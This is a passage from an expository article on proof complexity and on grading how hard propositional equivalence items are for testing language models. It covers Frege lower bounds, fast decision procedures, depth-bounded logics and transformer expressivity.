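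- If some row satisfies F, then F has no refutation and Ref(F) is false. Pavel Pudlák had shown in 2003 how to use the satisfying row to build a short resolution refutation of Ref(F).
- If no row satisfies F, then every resolution refutation of Ref(F) is exponentially long, if there is one at all. This was Atserias and Müller's new result.

Now suppose that an algorithm could automate resolution. If we ran it on Ref(F) for a suitable polynomial number of steps, it would find a refutation exactly when some row satisfies F. This would solve the satisfiability problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

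Less is known about stronger systems. Arteche and colleagues note that extended Frege is not automatable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has shown automating constant-depth Frege to be NP-hard on sets of clauses.

A tester should record separately how much work it takes to find a proof for each pair and how much it takes to check one, as Artemov and Kuznets do with their two tests of omniscience. Suppose a program applies 40 random rewriting steps to a formula and shows the model only the first and last lines. The tester then has a 40-step proof, but the model has to search for one. If the tester also shows the model the intermediate lines, the model only has to check them.

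Atserias and Müller's theorem rules out a method for finding proofs that works efficiently on every formula. Many scrambled formulas may still be easy to unscramble, so the theorem does not show that finding a proof for this particular pair is hard.

### What is known about the length of Frege proofs

Resolution has proven exponential lower bounds on proof size, but Frege systems have only much weaker ones. *Beat Ω(n²)*, an open-problems page last verified on 10 August 2026, lists the best known lower bounds for certain formulas of length n as order n² for proof size and order n for the number of lines. Both bounds go back to Jan Krajíček's 1995 textbook and also apply to extended Frege. They come from counting the subformulas that a proof has to contain. For a formula of 1,000 symbols, the n² bound is about a million symbols, up to a constant factor, and a computer could check a proof of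 that size almost instantly.

New results in 2026 concerned restricted proof systems. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (de Rezende, Engström and colleagues, 2026) proved lower bounds on the length of Frege-style refutations that cannot reuse a line and whose lines have limited size. In June, Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Provable Reductions in TFNP* that unconditional lower bounds were still known only for a fairly narrow class of weak systems.

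The wave of AI-generated mathematics in autumn 2026 does not seem to have produced a superpolynomial lower bound for Frege proofs. Fortnow's selection from the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which covers results up to 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns Frege proofs. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) still listed lower bounds for AC0[p]-Frege as open. This system is constant-depth Frege with the added ability to count modulo a prime p. It is weaker than full Frege, so a superpolynomial lower bound for Frege would have settled that problem too.

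The closest thing to a change came in November, when Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. As Computational Complexity explains, the proof shows that computing a polynomial called the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work by Santhanam and Tzameret showing that, if VP ≠ VNP, certain formulas have no short proofs in a system at least as strong as extended Frege. The new theorem appears to establish that assumption, but nobody knows whether the formulas are valid. If they are not, they have no proofs of any length, so they don't yet provide an example of a valid formula that needs a long Frege proof.

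A tester therefore cannot cite a theorem to show that an equivalence has no short proof in a Frege system, only say that none is known. Razborov considers only two kinds of formula to be good candidates for having no short Frege proofs: those expressing lower bounds on the size of circuits, such as "NP does not have small size circuits", and large random sets of clauses.

The shop's rota has about 4.33 conditions per letter. Random sets of three-term conditions are almost always impossible to satisfy above about 4.27 conditions per letter, so the rota would be a set of this kind if its conditions were random. A tester can generate such a set quickly, but confirming that a particular set is impossible to satisfy generally takes a search.

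Lu and colleagues point out why good candidates are rare. Knowing that a formula is valid usually requires a proof, and existing proof methods usually translate into polynomial-size Frege or extended Frege proofs. So if a tester knows from a mathematical argument that two statements are equivalent, and not just from a computer check of every case, the equivalence probably has a fairly short extended Frege proof. That proof may still be far beyond what a model can find unaided.

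### After the exponential-time hypothesis

Until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026, a tester could also use it to argue that an equivalence took a lot of computation to check. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October without human input, using 14 million output tokens.

Some conclusions that researchers drew from the hypothesis may still be true, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity. The examples there include lower bounds on the time needed to find groups of mutual friends in a network. But these conclusions have lost their support, so anyone who wants to use one to estimate how much computation a test item requires needs another argument for that conclusion.

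The running time of OpenAI's algorithm shows why real items did not become cheaper. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for the rota's 600 letters is about 633, worse than the 600 of a full truth table. The exponent doesn't fall to half of n until there are $2^{256}$ letters. Szeider worked from the algorithm's actual parameters and found even larger thresholds. The version with the best bound searches exhaustively until there are $2^{131071}$ letters, and the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does so until there are at least $2^{10^{10}}$.

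The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis did affect proof length in theory. A complete record of the algorithm's run on a set of clauses is a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense, since a checker can verify each step. So some proof system has a refutation of size $2^{o(n)}$ for every impossible set of three-term clauses, meaning that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Resolution is not such a system, because Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random sets of clauses almost always need resolution refutations of size $2^{cn}$ for some constant c above zero. Their proof did not depend on the exponential-time hypothesis.

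### Why growth rates do not price a test item

Terms such as "polynomial" and "exponential" describe growth over an infinite family of formulas, as Artemov and Kuznets's tests do, and may give no information about the particular formulas used to test a model.

For example, Razborov's survey gives a lower bound of the form $e^{\varepsilon n^{1/25}}$ on the length of depth-2 Frege refutations of the pigeonhole clauses, where n is the number of holes and ε is an unspecified positive constant. Even if ε were 1, the bound for 10 holes would be about 3 symbols, and it would not reach a million symbols until there were around $3 \times 10^{28}$ holes. The shortest refutation for 10 holes may be long, but this theorem does not show it.

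Polynomial bounds can also mislead by hiding large differences in proof length. Reckhow's result that all Frege systems are polynomially equivalent still allows a proof's length in one system to be the square of its length in another. A 1,000-line proof could then become a million lines, which matters for a model with a limited budget.

Saying that an item has a short proof in some system doesn't help either, because we can add any valid formula to a Frege system as a new axiom. The resulting system still meets Cook and Reckhow's definition of a proof system, and the formula has a one-line proof in it. A tester therefore has to fix the system before choosing the items, and then measure each item separately.

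### Measures for a single pair

The simplest measure is the fewest rewriting steps that turn one formula into the other. It is easy to explain and suits short pairs, but the number depends heavily on the list of rules. If the list includes contraposition, reaching the contrapositive takes one step instead of four. Finding the minimum also quickly becomes impractical. If each line allows 20 possible rewrites, there are about 10 trillion sequences of ten steps. When a program generates a pair by scrambling a formula, the number of steps it applied is only an upper limit on the minimum, because some steps may cancel out, as when the program adds a double negation and later removes it.

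For longer pairs, a tester can report the length of the shortest proof found in a named system, such as resolution or a particular Frege calculus. This is the best estimate of how much a model would have to check if it were given the proof, but it is only an upper limit because someone may find a shorter proof later. It also leaves out the work of finding the proof, which may be much greater than that of checking it.

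The number of conflicts a solver runs into measures search more directly. The solvers that Computational Complexity predicts will remain unbeaten in practice use conflict-driven clause learning. Such a solver chooses a value for a letter and works out which other values the clauses then force. A conflict occurs when a clause comes out false. The solver then uses resolution to derive a new clause that rules out the choices responsible, backs up and continues. When it derives the empty clause, it has proved the equivalence. The number of conflicts is roughly the number of new clauses it derives.

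A conflict count depends on the solver's version, its settings and the order of the clauses, so the tester should run the solver several times with different random seeds and report the median and the range. The count also leaves out the work between conflicts, which can be considerable on a large formula. Because the basic method relies on resolution, Haken's theorem implies that the number of conflicts grows exponentially on pigeonhole pairs, while a model that counts the pigeons needs almost no work. A solver with a special rule for counting would give a very different result.

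Most solvers can also write a proof log, which lists the derived clauses so that a separate program can check them. The size of the log shows how much a checker has to read. Tools can trim clauses that were not used to derive the final contradiction, so testers should state whether they measured the log before or after trimming. Some logs that a computer can check are far too long for a language model to read. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a problem about colouring Pythagorean triples, and the log took up about 200 terabytes.

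The size of a log does not show how short a proof could have been. DRAT, a widely used log format, allows new letters as abbreviations, which makes it about as powerful as extended Frege. Someone could write Cook and Reckhow's short pigeonhole argument in this format, but an ordinary solver would produce a log of exponential size. Log size also understates the work of checking, because the checker has to reconstruct many small steps the log leaves out.

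All these measures apply to formulas, while a model reads a question in words. Renaming the letters in the 561 pigeonhole clauses leaves every proof the same length, but a model that answers the locker question at once may not recognise the same problem in a list of clauses with scrambled names. The tester should therefore record each pair's wording along with these measures.

Pairs that look equivalent but aren't have no proof of equivalence to measure. For these, the tester can instead count the conflicts the solver reaches before it finds a truth-table row on which the two formulas differ. That row is easy to check, even if it took a long time to find.

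## Sorting equivalences with fast decision procedures

The number of conflicts a solver reaches can change from one run to the next, but many pairs don't need a solver at all. For formulas of certain shapes there is a fast decision procedure, meaning an algorithm that always ends with the right yes or no, and whose running time is known in advance to grow slowly. A tester can try several procedures on each pair, starting with the cheapest, and sort the pairs into four cost grades:

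- Grade 1: rewriting in near-linear time settles the pair. Near-linear means that the running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the formulas.
- Grade 2: a fast procedure settles it within the budget, which is the computation the model is allowed for an answer.
- Grade 3: a proof is hard to find, but there is one short enough to check within the budget.
- Grade 4: nobody knows an affordable proof.

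### Reordering and negation

The easiest pairs differ only in the order of their parts, like "(p and q) or r" and "r or (q and p)". Even these can give a general solver trouble. Guilloud and Kunčak (2021), in *Equivalence Checking for Orthocomplemented Bisemilattices in Log-Linear Time*, point out that solvers may take a very long time to match a large formula with a reordered copy of itself. Their own method starts from an algorithm for comparing trees:

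1. Give each letter a number, using the same number wherever the letter occurs in either formula.
2. Work upwards. For each "and" or "or" whose parts already have numbers, list those numbers and sort the list.
3. If the same connective has already occurred with the same list, reuse its number. Otherwise give it a new one.
4. The formulas match if they end up with the same number.

If p, q and r are numbered 0, 1 and 2, then "p and q" and "q and p" both have the list 0, 1, so both are numbered 3. Each whole formula is then an "or" with the list 2, 3, so both are numbered 4.

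Handling negation also requires De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B", and "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B". The textbook method applies these laws and cancels double negations until every "not" applies to a single letter. This takes linear time, but it can hide the fact that two parts of a formula are opposites. For example, "(a and b) or not (a and b)" is always true because the second part is the negation of the first, but once the second part has become "not a or not b", a program needs extra steps to detect this. Guilloud and Kunčak therefore rewrite each "A and B" as "not (not A or not B)", which leaves only "or" and "not". Their program also ignores grouping, drops repeated parts and simplifies "x or not x" to "true".

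All of this takes time of order n log² n for formulas with n symbols. A conditional and its contrapositive are a grade 1 pair because p→q and ¬q→¬p both reduce to "not p or q" when "if" is replaced with "or".

The method leaves out the absorption law, which makes "p or (p and q)" equivalent to p, and the distribution law, which makes "p and (q or r)" equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)". Formulas that match are equivalent, but equivalent formulas may not match if their equivalence depends on one of these laws.

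Guilloud and Kunčak also suggest building the method into proof systems, so that a rule requiring two identical formulas would accept any two the method can match. A tester who measures proof length could likewise leave out steps that only rearrange a formula's parts.

### Equalities

Suppose everyone in an office draws a name from a hat to decide who gives a present to whom. Here is an equivalence pair about the draw:

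- "If you start from Ann and follow the draw for three steps, you get back to Ann, and the same is true for five steps."
- "Ann drew her own name."

Congruence closure can settle pairs like this. If a is Ann and f(x) is the person whose name x drew, the first sentence gives two equations, f(f(f(a))) = a and f(f(f(f(f(a))))) = a.

1. Put each expression that occurs, including the ones inside other expressions, in a group of its own.
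2. Merge the groups of any two expressions that an equation makes equal.
3. If f(x) and f(y) both occur, and x and y are in the same group, merge the groups of f(x) and f(y). Repeat until nothing changes.

An equation follows from the given ones exactly when its two sides end up in the same group. Here, three steps lead back to Ann, so five steps lead to the same person as two. Five steps also lead to Ann, so two steps must as well. Three steps therefore lead to the same person as one. Three steps lead to Ann, so she drew her own name. Conversely, f(a) = a puts every expression in one group, so both equations hold.

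With a good implementation, this takes time of order n log n. It works for equations joined by "and", but if some are joined by "or", the program may have to consider cases separately.

### Lists of clauses

Two lists of clauses are equivalent when each implies every clause on the other. A list implies "x or y" if adding "not x" and "not y" to it leads to a contradiction.

Unit propagation is a quick way to look for a contradiction. When every term of a clause but one is false, the remaining term must be true. The program keeps applying this rule until some clause is false or nothing more follows, which takes linear time if it keeps an index of where each letter occurs. It finds a contradiction in the four conditions of the very small shop. Cal does not work, so Ben doesn't either, so Ann must, and that breaks the condition "Ann does not work or Ben works".

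Unit propagation can stop without finding a contradiction even when the list contains one, because some clauses may still have two or more undecided terms. For two kinds of list, a fast procedure can always determine whether there is a contradiction.

Horn clauses contain at most one letter without a negation. They include rules such as "if Ann and Ben work, Cal works", which is "Ann does not work, or Ben does not work, or Cal works" in clause form. If propagation stops without a contradiction on a list of Horn clauses, making every undecided letter false satisfies all of them, because each clause that is still open contains an undecided letter with a negation. Unit propagation therefore gives a definite answer in linear time, and comparing two Horn lists takes at most quadratic time. One example is the following pair:

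- "If Ann works, Ben works. If Ann and Ben work, Cal works."
- "If Ann works, Ben works. If Ann works, Cal works."

Clauses with at most two terms also have a linear-time method. It uses two arrows for each clause "x or y", one from "not x" to "y" and one from "not y" to "x". The list is impossible to satisfy exactly when, for some letter, arrows lead from the letter to its negation and back. For example, "Ann or Ben works, and if Ann works, Ben works" is equivalent to "Ben works". If Ben doesn't work, the arrows lead to "Ann works" and from there to "Ben works", so he must work. The method doesn't extend to clauses with three terms, like the ones in the big rota.

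### Parity

A parity constraint fixes whether the number of true letters in some group is odd or even. "Exactly one of Ann and Ben works" is one, because it makes the number odd. A tester can compare lists of such constraints by Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0:

1. Write each constraint as an equation, such as a + b = 1 for "exactly one of Ann and Ben works".
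2. Take the letters in a fixed order. For each letter, choose an equation that contains it and that you haven't yet chosen for another letter. If there is none, go on to the next letter.
3. Add the chosen equation to every other equation that contains the letter. The letter then cancels out of those equations.

Two lists of equations are equivalent exactly when they reduce to the same equations, ignoring order and any lines that read 0 = 0, or when both produce the contradiction 0 = 1. Checking this for n equations in n letters takes time of order n³.

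For example, suppose exactly one of Ann and Ben works, and exactly one of Ben and Cal works. The equations a + b = 1 and b + c = 1 reduce to a + c = 0 and b + c = 1. "Exactly one of Ann and Ben works, and Ann works exactly when Cal does" reduces to the same two equations, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

Testers should try Gaussian elimination on a parity item before converting it into clauses. In 1987, Alasdair Urquhart proved that some lists of parity constraints, once in clause form, need exponentially long resolution refutations. A solver limited to resolution would therefore make these items look very hard, although elimination solves them quickly.

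### Decision diagrams

A reduced ordered binary decision diagram can represent any propositional formula. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, who use such diagrams to train language models, describe how to build one:

1. Fix an order for the letters.
2. Branch on the first letter, with one path for true and one for false, then on the next letter, and so on until the value of the formula is settled on each path.
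3. Merge identical parts of the diagram, and delete any branching point whose two branches lead to the same place.

For "(x or y) and z" in the order x, y, z, the finished diagram has only three branching points. If x is true, the path goes straight to z, which settles the value. If x is false, the path goes to y, then to z if y is true or to "false" if y is false.

Once the variable order is fixed, equivalent formulas always have the same reduced binary decision diagram. For example, "(x or y) and z" and "(x and z) or (y and z)" have the same diagram, with three branching points, so comparing diagrams can show an equivalence that depends on the distributive law. If the diagrams differ, the formulas are not equivalent, and a path on which their results differ gives a row of the truth table that proves it.

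But diagrams can become very large. Consider the formula "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or ...", with 20 bracketed pairs. If each a comes just before its b in the order, the diagram has 40 branching points. If all the a's come first, it has more than two million, because it must distinguish every combination of values for the a's. For some formulas, no order helps. Randal Bryant, who introduced these diagrams in their reduced form in 1986, later proved that the diagram for the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers grows exponentially in every order. A tester who uses diagrams should therefore record the order of the letters and the largest size the diagram reached during construction.

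### Why small items are cheap

A 16-row truth table settles whether any two formulas built from four letters are equivalent, however complicated the formulas look. If each formula has 500 symbols, filling in both columns takes about 16,000 small steps, which is very little work for a computer.

Hard items need many letters, because a truth table has only 16 rows for four letters and 1,024 for ten. Even with many letters, one of the special procedures may settle an item quickly. Piling up brackets and negations on three or four letters may confuse a model, but the resulting item cannot belong in grade 3 or 4 unless the budget is too small for even a 16-row table.

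### Depth-bounded logics

Another way to measure difficulty is to count how many suppositions a reasoner has to keep in mind at once. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013) developed a series of logics based on this count in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth-bounded Boolean logics*.

Solares-Rojas (2025) explains the idea with sudoku in a review of *Depth-Bounded Reasoning. Volume I*, a book on these logics by D'Agostino, Modgil and Larese. If the numbers already on the grid rule out all but one candidate for a square, the player can write that candidate in ink. In a harder puzzle, the player has to pencil in a guess and see where it leads. The more guesses the player has to make inside other guesses, the harder the deduction.

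At level 0, the reasoner may use only what it already knows and cannot make suppositions. From "A or B" and "not A", it may infer "B". From "if A then B" and "not B", it may infer "not A", and from "A" it may infer "A or B". Each statement is therefore known to be true, known to be false, or undetermined.

At level 1, the reasoner may make one split. It picks a statement, supposes it true and then false, and keeps any conclusion that follows by level 0 steps in both cases. Level k allows k nested splits.

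*A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) illustrates level 1 with a puzzle by Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people get this wrong, mostly by answering that it cannot be determined. Level 0 gives no answer either, because we aren't told whether Anne is married. But if she is married, she is looking at George, who is not. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her, and he is married. The answer is "yes" in both cases.

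*An Informational View of Classical Logic* (D'Agostino 2015) gives a running time of order n² for level 0, where n is the total number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. Level k takes time of order $n^{k+2}$, provided that the reasoner splits only on formulas that occur in the premises or conclusion. Each level therefore runs in polynomial time.

Together, the levels also cover all of classical propositional logic. If an inference involves k letters, splitting on all of them gives every formula a definite value, as in a truth table, so level k is enough. This does not make equivalence easy to decide in general, because the exponent rises with k and no single level is known to be enough for every inference.

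Like other growth rates, the bound is a poor estimate of how many steps a particular item takes. For a pair with 100 symbols and 10 letters, the level 1 bound is about a million steps, up to a constant factor, while a truth table takes about 100,000.

The levels also rank some easy pairs differently from the rewriting method:

| Pair | Near-linear rewriting | Lowest level that settles it |
|---|---|---|
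| "not (p and q)" and "not p or not q" | yes | 1 |
| p→q and ¬q→¬p | yes | 1 |
| "p and (p or q)" and "p" | no | 0 |

A level 0 reasoner that knows p→q can infer that p is false when it learns that q is false. But it can't infer the contrapositive itself, because that requires a split on p. Level 0 can also infer p directly from "p and (p or q)", and the reverse, although the rewriting method leaves out this equivalence, which is a case of absorption. A tester should therefore not replace the grade 1 test with the level, which is more useful for ranking pairs within grade 2.

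The level also depends on how the reasoner argues. Take the premises "Ann or Ben works" and "Ann does not work or Ben works". Inferring directly that Ben works takes one split, on whether Ann works. But if the reasoner assumes that Ben does not work and derives a contradiction, level 0 steps are enough. Solares-Rojas adds that the logics have weak and strong versions, and that the same deduction can have a lower depth in the strong one. A tester who reports levels should name the version and say whether arguments by contradiction are allowed.

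### Limited belief and effort

Levesque and others developed a similar approach for computer systems that answer questions from a store of facts. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (Schwering, 2017) gives an example with two facts: Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and Sally's father is rich. At level 0, the system believes these facts but does not infer that Frank or Fred is rich. At level 1, it may split into cases according to who the father is. If he is Frank or Fred, then that man is rich. If he is anyone else, the first fact is false. So at level 1 the system believes that Frank or Fred is rich.

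In Schwering's logic, the system splits on all possible values of a term, not just on true and false, and can answer first-order as well as propositional questions. Each question comes with a level that limits how much effort the system may put into it. Schwering tried the system on Sudoku and Minesweeper and found that low levels were often enough for good results.

*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) defines a propositional version. An agent believes a statement at level k if it can confirm the statement using splits on letters nested at most k deep. De Morgan's laws and contraposition need no splits here, whereas they need one in D'Agostino's logic. An earlier logic in the same tradition required effort even for double negation, so an agent could believe "p or q" at level 0 without believing "p or not not q" at that level.

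Distribution can require a higher level in one direction than in the other. An agent who believes "(p and q) or (p and r)" at some level also believes "p and (q or r)" at that level, but the reverse doesn't always hold. An equivalence pair can therefore have a different level for each direction, and the tester should record the higher one.

Klassen and colleagues show that, for any fixed level, their system answers questions in polynomial time if each premise is a list of alternatives such as "(p and q) or (r and s)". Converting a long premise to this form can take exponential time. They expect this to matter little when a system stores many short facts, but a consistency evaluation may well contain one very long formula.

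*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) argues that limiting effort by level is easier to understand than stopping an ordinary reasoner after a time limit. Levels also help testers, because the number of nested suppositions a pair takes doesn't depend on the computer, whereas a solver that fails to finish in ten seconds today may finish in time on next year's computers. The levels were not designed for language models, though, so a tester would have to check whether models do worse as the level rises.

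### Polynomial identities

Equivalence has a counterpart in algebra. Two expressions are identical if they agree for all values of their letters, as these two do:

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) \quad\text{and}\quad (ac-bd)^2+(ad+bc)^2.$$

We can test this quickly by choosing random numbers for the letters and calculating both sides. If the results differ, the expressions are not identical. Different expressions can still agree by chance, but the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often. If two different polynomials have degree at most d, and we choose each value at random from a set of S numbers, they agree with probability at most d/S. The expressions above have degree 4, so if we choose values from 1 to 1,000, a single test misses a difference at most 0.4% of the time, and three independent tests all miss it less than once in 15 million.

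In *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow contrasts testing polynomials with testing Boolean formulas. A randomized algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a polynomial of moderate degree, built from additions and multiplications, is zero everywhere, but checking whether a Boolean formula is false everywhere is coNP-complete.

Random testing fails for Boolean formulas because two formulas can differ in a single row of their truth tables. For example, "All fifty switches are on" is true in only one row and a contradiction is true in none, so a random row has about one chance in $10^{15}$ of showing the difference.

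We could try to turn formulas into polynomials by replacing "and" with multiplication and "not p" with 1 − x, where x stands for p. But then "p and p" becomes x², while "p" is just x. These are equal only when x is 0 or 1, so a test that compares them at random numbers would wrongly reject the pair.

Polynomial identities can go in grade 2 if the random tests for them fit the budget. Random testing isn't strictly a decision procedure, so the tester should report the chance of error along with the grade.

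### Giving an item its grade

Before collecting any answers, the tester should publish the list of procedures and the limit on their steps. Each equivalence pair then goes through the following checks:

1. Run the rewriting method. If the formulas match, the pair is in grade 1.
2. If they don't, run the other procedures, stopping each one when it reaches the budget. If one of them proves the equivalence, the pair is in grade 2. Record which procedure it was and how many steps it took.
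3. If none succeeds, look for a proof by other means, such as a long solver run or the construction that produced the pair. If the proof is short enough to check within the budget, the pair is in grade 3.
4. Otherwise the pair is in grade 4.

Grades 2, 3 and 4 depend on the budget, so the tester should keep the step counts in case the budget changes. A pair can also move to a lower grade if someone finds a faster procedure or a shorter proof.

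A grade 4 pair can still be a known equivalence, for example when a solver has proved it but the log is far too long for the model to check. If nobody knows whether two formulas are equivalent, the pair can't be used, because different answers might both be right.

Pairs that look equivalent but aren't don't get a grade.

### A worked example

Take the formula (p∧q)→r, where ∧ stands for "and". Let p be "the first key is turned", q "the second key is turned", and r "the safe opens". The formula is true unless both keys are turned and the safe stays shut. The table compares it with eight other formulas, where s and t are extra letters and ↔ means "if and only if":

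| Reformulation | Grade | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| r or ¬(q∧p) | 1 | reordering |
| p→(q→r) | 1 | De Morgan and regrouping |
| (p→r) or (q→r) | 1 | De Morgan and dropping a repeated r |
| (p∧q)→(p∧q∧r) | 2 | 8 rows |
| ((p∧q∧s)→r) ∧ ((p∧q∧¬s)→r) | 2 | 16 rows |
| (p∧q)→(r or the 561 pigeonhole clauses) | 3 | a short counting argument |
| (p∧q)→(r or the 2,600 rota conditions) | 4 | no affordable proof known |
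| (t↔(p∧q)) ∧ (t→r) | not equivalent | 16 rows |

The grade 1 formulas all reduce to "not p, or not q, or r". The third shows that an equivalence can be quick to check and still look wrong in English. "If the first key is turned, the safe opens, or if the second key is turned, the safe opens" sounds as though one key might be enough. But the formulas have the same truth table, so symbols are safer here than ordinary prose. Changing the "or" to "and" gives a different formula, because it is false when only one key is turned and the safe stays shut.

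The grade 2 formulas need distribution, so the rewriting method can't match them with the original. The formula containing s splits the claim into two cases, for example one where it is snowing and one where it isn't. The extra letter makes the formula look harder but only doubles the truth table from 8 rows to 16.

The long formulas use separate letters for the pigeons and the rota, and "the clauses" means all of them joined by "and". The joined clauses are false in every row of the truth table, so "r or the clauses" is equivalent to r. The difficult part is proving that the clauses can't all be true together. The pigeonhole pair belongs in grade 3 only if the tester's solver runs out of budget and the short argument fits within that budget. If the tester's list includes a procedure that can count, the pair may drop to grade 2. The rota pair stays in grade 4 until someone finds a refutation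 short enough to check.

The last formula in the table is easy to misclassify because it is only equisatisfiable with the original, meaning that either both can be true or neither can. It introduces t as an abbreviation for "p and q", as programs do when they convert a formula to clauses for a solver. Equisatisfiability is enough for detecting a contradiction, but it is much weaker than equivalence. For example, "p" and "not p" are equisatisfiable, since each is true in some row of the truth table.

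Of the 16 rows for p, q, r and t, the original formula is true in 14 and the new one in only 7. For example, if neither key is turned but the safe opens and t is true, the original is true and the new formula is false, because t does not match "p and q". A tester who generates pairs with a solver's conversion tool could mark a model down for correctly giving different answers. The tester can repair the pair by also adding the definition t↔(p∧q) to the original, and a 16-row table shows that the two are then equivalent.

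## Setting the model's budget

The boundaries between grades 2, 3 and 4 depend on the model's budget. A language model that must answer immediately can do less than the same model with room for 50,000 words of working, and access to a solver also changes what it can do. Complexity theorists have worked out how much the written working adds, at least for idealised versions of today's models.

### What one pass can compute

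Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list using a weighted average of information from other positions in the text. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. This process, called a single pass, uses the same number of layers however long the question is.

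Theorists compare a pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates such as "and", "or" and "not" that turns true-or-false inputs into one output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. The comparison uses two classes of problems, and in both the number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output "true" when more than half of their inputs are true.
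- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with at most two inputs to a gate. Doubling the length of the input lengthens the longest path by only a constant number of gates. Every TC0 problem is also in NC1.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why a single pass stays within TC0. Small circuits of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer, using majority gates to help compute the averages. Because the number of layers is fixed, stacking these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. The argument assumes that the number of digits the model keeps for each value grows only logarithmically with input length.

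Evaluating a Boolean formula means working out whether it is true, given the value of every variable. Sam Buss proved in 1987 that this problem is complete for NC1, so if a single pass could evaluate every formula, however long, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

The difficulty comes from nesting. The rota's conditions are only two levels deep, with groups of "or" joined by "and". A fixed-depth circuit can check a particular rota against any number of such conditions, so in principle a single pass can too. But nobody knows of a fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size that evaluates formulas with brackets nested to any depth.

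Nobody has proved that there isn't one, either. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would have settled it, because P contains NC1. In October, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) described strong lower bounds for depth-two threshold circuits as a current frontier. These circuits use a weighted form of the majority gate. Separating TC0 from NC1 requires strong lower bounds for threshold circuits of every fixed depth.

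November's results did not close the gap. Computational Complexity explains that VP ≠ VNP concerns algebraic circuits, which may be much weaker than Boolean ones. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports two more lower bounds from the same week, on matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms, but these also concern arithmetic.

*Amplifying Lower Bounds by Means of Self-Reducibility* (Allender and Koucký, 2009) shows that if formula evaluation has TC0 circuits of polynomial size, then for every ε above zero it has TC0 circuits with only about $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ wires. A fairly modest lower bound would therefore be enough to separate TC0 from NC1, such as a proof that TC0 circuits of every fixed depth need at least $n^{1.01}$ wires to evaluate formulas. No one has found such a proof, so a tester who writes that a single pass cannot evaluate every formula should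 add "unless TC0 = NC1". Even with that condition, the claim is about formulas of unlimited length, and a model with a hundred layers may have no trouble with a formula of fifty symbols.

### What reasoning text adds

A model can also write out its working before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can store a result and build on it. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing roughly t tokens.

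A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one square at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find out what is on the current square, the transformer does three things:

1. It adds up all the moves so far to work out where the machine is.
2. It finds the last time the machine was on that square.
3. It looks up what the machine wrote there.

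If the number of reasoning tokens can grow polynomially with the length of the question, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They can't solve problems outside P, because a Turing machine can simulate t tokens of reasoning about a question of length n in roughly t² + n² steps.

The table applies these results to tasks from earlier sections. NL is a class between NC1 and P, and one of its hardest problems is finding a route through a network of one-way links.

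| Task | Can one pass always do it? | Reasoning that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given rota against a list of conditions | yes, in principle | none |
| Evaluate a nested formula from given values | only if TC0 = NC1 | roughly proportional to its length |
| Find out whether two-term clauses conflict | only if TC0 = NL | roughly quadratic |
| Find out whether Horn clauses conflict | only if TC0 = P | roughly quadratic |
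| Decide whether any two formulas are equivalent | only if P = NP | no polynomial amount, unless P = NP |

The quadratic entries are based on Merrill and Sabharwal's point about routes through networks. A program that takes linear time on a computer with random access to its memory takes about quadratic time on a Turing machine, and so needs a quadratic number of tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a very short piece of reasoning, growing only with the logarithm of the question's length, adds a little power. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that neither such reasoning nor a polynomial number of blank filler tokens takes the transformer beyond TC0. For extra tokens to add power, the model has to write intermediate results and use them.

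*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, however long a model's reasoning is, allowing longer reasoning lets it solve more problems. Some problems need more than order $n$ tokens but can be solved with order $n^{1.01}$, and the same holds at every longer length. The proof doesn't show that any of these problems is an equivalence.

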